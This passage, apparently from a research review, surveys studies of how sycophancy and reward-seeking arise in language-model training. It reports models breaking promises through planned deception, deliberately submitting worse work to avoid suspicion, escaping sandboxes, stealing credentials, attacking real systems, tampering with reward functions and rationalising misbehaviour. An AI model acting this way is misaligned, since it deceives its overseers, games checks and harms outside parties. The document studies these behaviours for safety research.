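Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o had both already been through earlier training, so neither case shows where sycophancy starts. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model to imitate example answers. They then train it on preferences, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model but has the same KL-penalised objective as reinforcement learning with one. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

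Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. Another measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third covers social sycophancy, such as validating users or accepting a doubtful premise when they ask for advice. The scores, in per cent, were:

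| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
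| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already present by the end of SFT. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on opinions in OLMo 3, came from the final stage of reinforcement learning, where human raters' preference for agreement is an unlikely cause.

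These results weaken the case that raters make models sycophantic, but they don't rule out reward training as a cause. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had been through preference training. A model that imitates them could inherit the effects of their rewards.

The high base scores in the first three rows also need careful interpretation, since a base model may drop a correct answer because it handles conversation badly. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, avoid some of this problem by measuring the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice options. They define the model's lead as the log-odds of its own answer over the one the user suggests, and the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The suggestion can change the model's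 answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 overcomes a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5, so a model that rarely changes its answer may be confident in that answer rather than resistant to the user's suggestion.

This measure separated sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five model families into two behaviours. The first is deference to a claim that appears alongside the question. Every base model already showed it, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the released model ranked a pair of claims in the same order as its base model. Some of this deference is reasonable use of evidence, but some is only a response to suggestion, since a sentence that merely mentioned an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

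The second behaviour is abandoning an answer when the user disagrees. When the user replied that the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were less confident in, and between 6% and 52% of the fifth they were most confident in. If the user named a different answer, the released models switched to it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after SFT, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

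### A representation that forms early

A character that a base model can already play should leave some trace in its activations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, average the activations in each case, and subtract:

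v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation with its opposite)

Adding v to the activations while the model writes should make the trait stronger. Researchers also use such vectors to monitor fine-tuning and to filter training data.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted these vectors from OLMo 3 at 17 points during its base-model training. A usable sycophancy vector existed after about 0.22% of that training. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones. The results were similar in Apertus, which was trained on different data. Later training can therefore use a representation of sycophancy that the base model learned from human text, rather than having to build one.

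In OLMo 3, adding the sycophancy vector had less effect after preference training than after SFT. This doesn't show that preference training suppresses sycophancy, because the experiment only measures how strongly the model responds when someone adds the vector. A model can become harder to steer towards sycophancy while becoming more sycophantic on its own.

### Sycophancy from data that contains almost none

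The same preference stage did make OLMo 3 more sycophantic on another measure. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 factual questions that all their models answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The much smaller change in the table comes from a test with longer, escalating arguments, and the model already gave in to those most of the time before DPO.

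The preference data contains hardly any examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. Blank and colleagues also looked for the general preference for agreement that Shapira's account would predict, and did not find it. Chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often, in 5.9% and 6.4% of cases. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

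The sycophancy seems to come from which models wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When the team trained on these pairs alone, sycophancy reached 35%, and when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, it fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of writers, the ratio of their sycophancy predicted the trained model's sycophancy well.

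This result fits the idea of conditioning on an author. If one model C writes every chosen answer and another model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), the log of how many times more likely C was than R to write y. In the formula for the target distribution, this reward multiplies each output's probability by (p_C(y)/p_R(y))^β. Every answer is then evidence about its writer, and training moves the model towards C's habits, including ones the answers do not show. This would also explain why removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help, since nearly every pair contains a little of the evidence.

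### A sycophantic character or a habit of agreeing?

Blank's experiment is the best evidence here that selection can act on something broader than a habit, because the training data barely covered the situation in which the behaviour appeared. But the experiment selected for resemblance to one model over another, so sycophancy was favoured because it was one of that model's traits, not because flattery scored well.

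Two other findings are evidence for a general trait. Yang and colleagues derived a direction from one-letter answers to opinion questions and added it while models wrote free-form answers to 20 prompts based on misguided beliefs. A judge's sycophancy score, out of 100, rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo 3. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned on one topic carried over to other topics, and often to other settings.

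Many of the models trained on gameable users, however, did not do clearly worse on ordinary sycophancy tests, as they should have if a single sycophantic character had taken over. Deference to a claim and surrender to a challenge also appear at different stages of training, whereas a single character should have made them rise together. The networks' activations also suggest that there is no single character. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied seven kinds of misleading cue in five model families. Each cue had its own direction in the activations, and the overlap between directions varied by model. In Llama, the direction for accepting a user's suggestion partly opposed the one for sticking to a wrong answer that the prompt had attributed to the model. These separate directions are weak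 evidence about flattery, because most of the cues have little to do with pleasing anyone, but earlier work that Blank and colleagues cite also found separate directions for agreement and for praise.

Even if a model's sycophancy does come from a character it has learned, that character could be one of several. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) hypothesizes that a gentle and dependent personality, an insincere and ingratiating one, and an anxious one could each produce sycophancy. They would agree with the same user for different reasons, so they might behave differently once agreement was no longer rewarded.

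The findings fit a model with several agreeable habits better than one that has learned to play a single sycophantic character. Some of these habits come from human text and some from imitating other assistants. Training strengthens them where agreement is rewarded and weakens them where correction is. The habits share enough mechanisms that training on one can affect others, but it doesn't do so reliably. A cleaner test would start from one base model, reward agreement in a single setting, such as disputes over arithmetic, and measure how often the model flatters, defers and backs down in all other settings. If the model had learned a sycophantic character, all three should increase together, even on prompts where agreement was never rewarded.

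## Does reinforcement learning produce models that act on what the grader wants?

A researcher can catch a sycophant by checking its answers against the facts, but no such check catches an evaluator-modeller when the grader rewards what the developers intended. If a developer asks for a parser and the grader tests it thoroughly, a sincere helper and an evaluator-modeller will both write one that works, and more tests of this kind won't distinguish them. They behave differently only where the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want, and developers tend to fix such cases once they know about them.

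Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some mention graders in it. This is useful evidence, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, or mention the grader and then do something unrelated. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed that the grader rewarded something else. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this sensitivity "reward-seeking", regardless of whether the model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Their term therefore covers every evaluator-modeller, including schemers.

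### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new belief in the prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study. They asked a model for a random odd number and left stray metadata in the prompt indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But a capable model may notice that such a prompt is a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

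The team therefore changed the model's beliefs through training, with a method called synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and textbook pages, that all take an invented fact for granted. The researchers then train the model under study to predict this text, much as a base model learns from the web. In one set of documents, the invented fact was that OpenAI's graders treat list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, as a sign of expertise. Each set had about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens. The documents described only what someone rewards or prefers. If they had shown AI systems acting on those preferences, the model might simply have copied the behaviour.

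A single set of documents gives ambiguous results. If a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be seeking the reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In preliminary tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. When it learned of a fictional EU regulation on coding style, it concluded that leadership must want to comply and changed its code accordingly.

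Højmark and colleagues solve this by setting the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants some feature f while the developer wants its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers with the feature, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). Log-odds allow for the fact that a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap and one that follows the developer has a negative gap. A model with a firm habit of its own, which ignores both, has a gap of zero. The design also separates a reward-seeker from the misinformed helper, who should stop following the grader once it learns that the developer wants the opposite.

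### A promise to a supervisor

The clearest results concern honesty. The team compared two checkpoints (saved copies of the network), one early and one late, from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task. A supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model can keep its promise and fail, or break it and finish. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise after learning from the documents:

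| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Changing which side the grader was on roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70.

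The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewards finished tasks therefore changed its behavior little, while documents saying that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal, as we would expect if the model had already learned to expect reward for finishing the task. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often with either set of documents than without them. The team suspects that thousands of pages about honesty made promises more salient in general.

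The 9% figure is not reassuring either. In that condition, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at all costs, so the model was honest when the grader wanted honesty and its developers did not. A character who valued honesty for its own sake would have kept its word in both conditions. In one transcript from the other condition, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it kept its promise, and made a plan it called "explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript by hand, so it shows that such reasoning occurs, not that it is typical.

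The checkpoints differed in the same way in a second test, in which the model must falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. If honesty depends this much on the grader, safety training might mainly teach a model what graders reward in particular settings. There is some preliminary support for this from earlier work by several of the same researchers, in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

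### Fourteen coding tests

The team tested whether the effect extends beyond honesty by using three coding style choices that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail at once. They set the grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against each other in pairs. EU law served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. Testing three style choices, six pairs and two directions required 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, and the team used four checkpoints from the same o3 run. They averaged the gaps over 14 coding evaluations.

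The gaps in favour of the grader trended upward through training, while those between the other parties stayed flat or moved much less. The next table gives the estimated probability that the average gap in favour of the first party was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one. The second column includes only answers whose chain of thought correctly recalled something from the documents.

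| Pair | All answers | Answers with correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grader or users | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Grader or leadership | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Grader or EU law | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Users or leadership | 0.623 | 0.638 |
| Users or EU law | 0.980 | 0.889 |
| Leadership or EU law | 0.835 | 0.598 |

The preference for users over EU law very probably grew too, but only slightly. Grader-following clearly rose on short Python tasks and on the coding part of the promise test. On a set of programming exercises, the probability of a rise was only 60–81%, and on a task that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

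The second column of the table includes only answers that recall the documents correctly, because the late checkpoint mentions them more often and so has more chances to act on them. The rise remains under this filter, but on the ten evaluations that the team added to its original four, the filter keeps at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and the comparisons that don't involve the grader use only two to four evaluations. The rise also appears among answers of similar length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. Another possible explanation is that, with more training, the model finds it less plausible that a company's leadership would care about quotation marks. When the team asked the checkpoints how realistic the documents were, the later one gave slightly lower ratings, but the drop was similar for all four parties.

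It is harder to tell whether the model chose the grader over the user or never considered the user. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned anything from the documents, it was almost always the grader's preference. Filtering for correct recall doesn't solve this problem, because an answer that recalls only the grader's side still passes. A model that considers only its grader is still an evaluator-modeller, but it hasn't chosen between the grader's wishes and the user's. The promise test comes closer to showing such a choice, at least in the transcript where the model recalled both sides.

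### Does the measure find what it should?

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models whose aims they already knew. To make these models, they told gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to serve one of three parties (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership) in tasks where the three disagreed. They kept the transcripts in which it did so and rewrote the reasoning to make pleasing that party look like the model's own goal. Training on these transcripts produced three models, each with the goal of pleasing a different party.

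On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points depending on whether the grader or users preferred them. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also gave the expected results on three other evaluations, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on all three. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing model had moved towards users relative to it on every evaluation. The method therefore detected the direction of the change, but its absolute readings are less trustworthy. All three models also had rather shallow training, which taught them to write openly about pleasing someone. A preference formed over a long run of reinforcement learning might be harder to detect.

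Redwood Research had trained two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 (an open Chinese model), without the researchers' involvement. The training used coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. On short Python tasks, the gap in the use of comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three opponents, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b. It rose only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, and Redwood's separate impression was that this model had taken to hacking less than gpt-oss-120b had. The other two style features showed the same pattern. Across the remaining evaluations, the gaps were generally larger in the models that had learned to hack than in the original models, with some exceptions for Kimi K2.5.

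This comparison is better causal evidence than the o3 trend because each model differs from its original only in the training that rewarded hacking. The models also seem to have learned more than how to edit test files. The documents never mentioned editing test files, and learning only that trick would not explain why a model changes its quotation marks for a grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could track the gap during training, since a sudden rise might mean that the grader has begun to reward behavior the model would classify as unintended.

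They also tried the simpler method of stating everyone's preferences in the prompt. They found grader-following in both o3 checkpoints but could not rank the two consistently, and in several conditions the early checkpoint had the larger gap. Results were also inconsistent for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. In one condition it favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points against two opponents, but after the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden test, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In some transcripts, it sided with the user because its reasoning treated the conflict as a test.

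The team concludes that prompting is unreliable for comparing checkpoints, partly because its results contradict the order they expected and the documents produced. This is somewhat circular, since prompting could have served as an independent check on the documents. The team also distrusts the prompts because the late checkpoint reasons more about being tested, and because it follows ordinary instructions less well, which would shrink its gaps whatever its aims.

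Models seemed much less suspicious of what they had learned from documents. The team scanned about 80,000 answers for signs that a model thought its new beliefs might be a test, and found one possible case in a reward hacker and none in the o3 checkpoints. But a model could have such doubts without writing them down, and more capable models may learn to recognise the method. The o3 trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. If a new model showed no gap, it might not follow its grader, or it might not have absorbed the beliefs in the documents, which often happened before the team refined its training recipe.

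### Reasoning about graders without a prompt

Developers have also found models reasoning about graders when nobody asked them to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this reasoning became more common over the same o3 run. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming differs from evaluator-modelling because a model may think about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards.

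Højmark and colleagues collect similar reports from Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models' behaviour and risks. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their answers to it. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a slightly worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In this second case, the model wanted a high score but was also managing what a possible reviewer would think.

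Models' written reasoning doesn't reveal every case in which they act on what the grader wants. On evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. Researchers can look for the missing cases in a model's activations. One monitor that did this found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

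The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that Anthropic could tell from the network's internals which environments were easy to hack, and that this distinction sharpened as training went on. When researchers steered the activations away from the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that thinking about the grader was helping the model earn reward, which is the condition Alex Turner's argument sets for reward to strengthen such thoughts.

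### What else does reward hacking bring with it?

A model that acts on its grader's wishes might do worse than cheat on tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that discovered reward hacks went on to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, a term they also use for the effect of training on insecure code. The experiment ran from base-model training through to reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in production, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute. As the title of their study indicates, they found some of the effect outside a company's production training.

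A larger experiment at Anthropic had a different result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They wanted to see what might happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent hacking. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the training started from an early reinforcement learning snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8.

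Besides cheating on tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key in simulated cybersecurity tasks. In one simulation, the researchers told it that it had real internet access and was not permitted to target anything outside the exercise. It described another organisation's infrastructure as real, then attacked it anyway. In another, it found notes from a previous agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the site appeared to be real and attacked it. The snapshot it started from never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations. In other tests, Hacker-Opus tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building bioweapons because a grader would reward it.

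Hacker-Opus appeared aligned, however, where there was no clear grader or where misbehaving would not have raised its score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode. The risk report adds that it showed no sign of classic emergent misalignment and did not cover for its own hacking when it served as a monitor. This makes Hacker-Opus the best example so far of a reward-seeker in the narrow sense. The o3 results could equally come from a schemer, but a schemer would have more reason than a narrow reward-seeker to care about its own survival and later episodes.

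Both Anthropic experiments show that hacking in training can lead to serious harm, but the harm appeared in different places. The experiments differ in several respects at once, so we can only suggest causes. One possible cause is the variety of the hacks. If training is like conditioning on an author, a model's hacks are evidence about which character it is playing. That character could be malicious, or it could be a reward-seeker, which cares more about scores. Suppose the malicious character would use an available hack half the time and the reward-seeker would do so nine times out of ten. If one character persists across environments, each environment in which the model hacks multiplies the odds of the reward-seeker over the malicious character by 1.8. Even if the malicious character started out a thousand times likelier, the reward-seeker would be more likely after 12 environments, and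 far more likely after 80. With a narrower set of coding tasks, the malicious character might remain more likely.

A model's starting point may matter too. Hacker-Opus began as a model that had already been through some reinforcement learning, and Claude Opus 4.8 was speculating about graders early in its training. Such a model can explain its hacks as what the grader rewards, without concluding that it is malicious. A model that starts hacking without this explanation may be more likely to conclude that it is the kind of character who does wrong. This idea fits the finding that inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, partly reduces the broader misalignment. Training may also have given Hacker-Opus separate characters for graded and ungraded situations.

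The tests could explain part of the difference. The risk report describes Hacker-Opus as much more aware of graders and evaluations than usual. A reward-seeker that recognises an alignment test has a reason to behave well in it, because a grader might score the test. Qi and colleagues say that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that the model is misaligned at all. But the simulated attacks were also tests, and in them, to get the answer key, the model did things that no alignment evaluator would approve of. It seems to pursue whichever score the task offers, and to behave well by default when it sees none.

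## Does training select one character, or a different one for each context?

In Anthropic's simulations, Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems to get an answer key, yet it behaved well when there was no score to gain. This behavior could come from a single reward-seeking character or from two characters, one for graded tasks and one for everything else. Betley's *RL creates split personas* (2026) argues for the second explanation. Betley accepts the persona selection model's claim that later training strengthens the Assistant, but adds that a model with enough reinforcement learning adopts, in each context, the character most likely to earn reward there. A character includes beliefs as well as values, so one context might bring out an Assistant convinced that it is in a simulation. Betley offers no new experiments and describes the idea as far from proven.

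The target distribution allows a different character for each context, because it reweights outputs separately for each prompt. Training favours a consistent character only where consistency helps to earn reward. A model that acts optimally on accurate beliefs would earn the maximum reward, but so would a model that acts, in each situation, on whatever beliefs are most useful there. Betley suspects that reinforcement learning finds the second kind of model more easily.

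### How a model could split

Suppose a coding environment rewards hacking. According to Betley, each rewarded hack causes a general update ("hacking is acceptable") and a conditional one ("hacking is acceptable in tasks like this"). Training in other environments weakens or cancels the general update, but part of the conditional update survives because those environments contain no tasks of that kind.

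For example, suppose the log-odds of misbehaving are the sum of a general term and a term for the context, and that this sum starts at −7 everywhere, a probability of about 0.1%. Training on hackable coding tasks adds 4 to the general term and 4 to the coding term, so the model misbehaves 73% of the time in coding tasks and 5% of the time in chat. Alignment training on chat then subtracts 4 from the general term. Misbehaviour in chat returns to 0.1%, but in coding tasks it falls only to 5%, about fifty times the rate in chat. The chat training then has almost no misbehaviour left to correct. If the hackable tasks remain in the training mix, they will raise the coding term again.

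Betley also expects misbehaviour to reinforce itself within a context. Rewarding something slightly bad makes worse behaviour more likely in similar situations, and training can then reward that too. A model that would never have tried a blatant hack at the start of training could reach one in small steps.

### Switching characters without wanting reward

Marks and colleagues describe a mechanism that could switch between characters. They set out a range of views about where a trained model's goals come from. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and only acts the part of the Assistant. At the other, it resembles an operating system that simulates the Assistant and has no goals. The "router" view lies between these and holds that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, the router could search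 for a character that each user finds engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it.

A router could also deceive people without playing a liar. Suppose the base model can play one character whose knowledge runs to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies about the Olympics. Or it could play the up-to-date character most of the time and, when the Olympics come up, switch to the other character, who would truthfully say it didn't know.

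In the same way, a model might get high reward by playing a patient helper in chat and a ruthless competitor in hackable coding tasks, although neither character thinks about the grader. Liu's comparison of specialists and generalists suggested that a general reward-seeker has the advantage when a network must use one strategy for every task, but a network with a router can use different strategies for different tasks.

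Marks and colleagues expect that a router would be crude compared with the characters it chooses between, and that it might fail on tasks unlike those in training. Its effective goal should therefore be easy to predict from the training tasks. The model would still be playing some character at every moment, whichever one the router chose.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Betley relies most on *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which tested remedies for emergent misalignment. The team asked each model ordinary questions and then similar ones containing a cue from the training data.

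In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. When asked how to make a quick buck, the model never gave a misaligned answer. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it did so 4.3% of the time. Other experiments mixed insecure code with harmless chat, followed the insecure code with harmless chat, or had users request the insecure code for teaching. The cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string or, in the teaching case, a prompt about preparing class materials. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

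| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% chat | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

With a cue present, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme positions and deceived people on topics unrelated to the training data. Because the behavior was so broad, the results are evidence of a hidden character and not just a hidden habit. But very little of this behavior remained after the 10,000 later chats. In the original work on insecure code, a coding cue raised the share of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%.

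A model can adopt a character even when the prompt forbids it. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this prompt, the models almost never gave their name as Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When tested with the prompt, the inoculated models nearly always did. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

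All of these results came from supervised fine-tuning. The effect was weaker when the fine-tuning resembled reinforcement learning in either of two ways, by using the model's own outputs or by keeping the reasoning in the training examples. The team trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them, then tested the models on other questions with the same prompt. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's outputs and 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, gave them 6.3% of the time when the team removed the reasoning from the training examples and 3.1% when they left it in.

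The closest evidence from reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production environments. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, safety training removed the hacking models' misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. Betley's mechanism predicts this pattern, because the safety training had used chat-like prompts.

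Released models have milder problems of this kind. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They trace such failures to training data assembled from separate datasets, each with its own style, which teaches a model to treat accidental features of a prompt as cues for how to respond. An automated search for prompts that provoke unwarranted contradictions had a success rate of 52% for Haiku 4.5 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search selected for failures, these figures don't show how often such failures occur in normal use. The finding supports Betley's claim that training ties behaviour to context, but a habit of contradicting correct arithmetic is too narrow to count as a character.

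### Steering a model towards an automated grader

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026), a follow-up to Betley's post, looks for the split inside a network. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a script or a person would judge the answer. They used these to build a steering vector for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, in the same way as a persona vector. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to kill in a simulated scenario and more likely to give answers it knew to be false. Steering towards the person had the opposite effect.

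Merely guessing what a script rewards wouldn't obviously lead a model to kill anyone, so the researchers see a broader change of character. But some results don't fit a simple division into a good and a bad character. Steering towards the person increased sycophancy, and it also increased reward hacking on a benchmark of impossible coding tasks. Steering towards the script reduced deception in text-based games.

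The prompts had varied who judges the answer together with whether the judge checks for correctness or overall quality, so a commenter then tested the two separately. With weak steering, the model killed in 72% of runs whichever judge it was steered towards, but varying what the judge checked for raised the rate from 56% for quality to 78% for correctness. Reward hacking, however, depended on who the judge was. If a single ruthless character were behind both behaviors, killing and reward hacking should have risen together. With stronger steering, even a random direction moved the rate of leaking secrets between 48% and 94%, so the larger effects in these scenarios are hard to interpret.

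### Learning to believe what pays

Betley's account also explains how a model could learn to cheat without deciding to do wrong. A well-behaved model almost never writes "I'm going to cheat now", so training rarely has a chance to reinforce it. The model is more likely to write that the user wants the shortcut, or that nothing done in a simulation causes harm. If such thoughts precede high scores, training makes them more common. The most useful would be a thought that excuses many kinds of misbehaviour, such as "this is only a simulation".

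Betley's main example is an incident that Anthropic reported. Claude Mythos 5 was about to publish a software package and noted that doing so on the real internet would be an attack. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation because it did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities securing its connections. When automated scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the simulation.

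Suppose some training environments reward attacks on real systems, make honest success harder and never penalise the attack. A model with scruples about such attacks then earns more reward when it wrongly concludes that a system is simulated than when it correctly concludes that the system is real. Betley predicts that such a model would still answer sensibly if asked whether the environment looked real, but would call the same environment a simulation once it had a task that required an attack. Anthropic noted that its most recent model stopped when it realised that its environment was real. Betley suspects that this model had simply had less reinforcement learning so far.

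Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced motivated reasoning experimentally. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the same method as Williams and colleagues, to comply with harmful requests or to prefer one kind of option, such as a payoff now over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that demanded the opposite behaviour. As training went on, the model broke these principles more often and justified doing so with more strained arguments. For example, it argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism. The effect appeared both in a model trained to take risks and in one trained to avoid them, so it doesn't require a malicious character.

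The principles were absent during training, so reward could not have taught the model to argue around them. The experiment shows that a model will defend a trained habit when an instruction forbids it, but not that reward selects the most convenient belief, which is the more worrying part of Betley's account. In most settings, the test instructions also told the model to say what it thought the right answer was before going through the principles. That order encourages rationalisation, although the effect usually appeared without it too.

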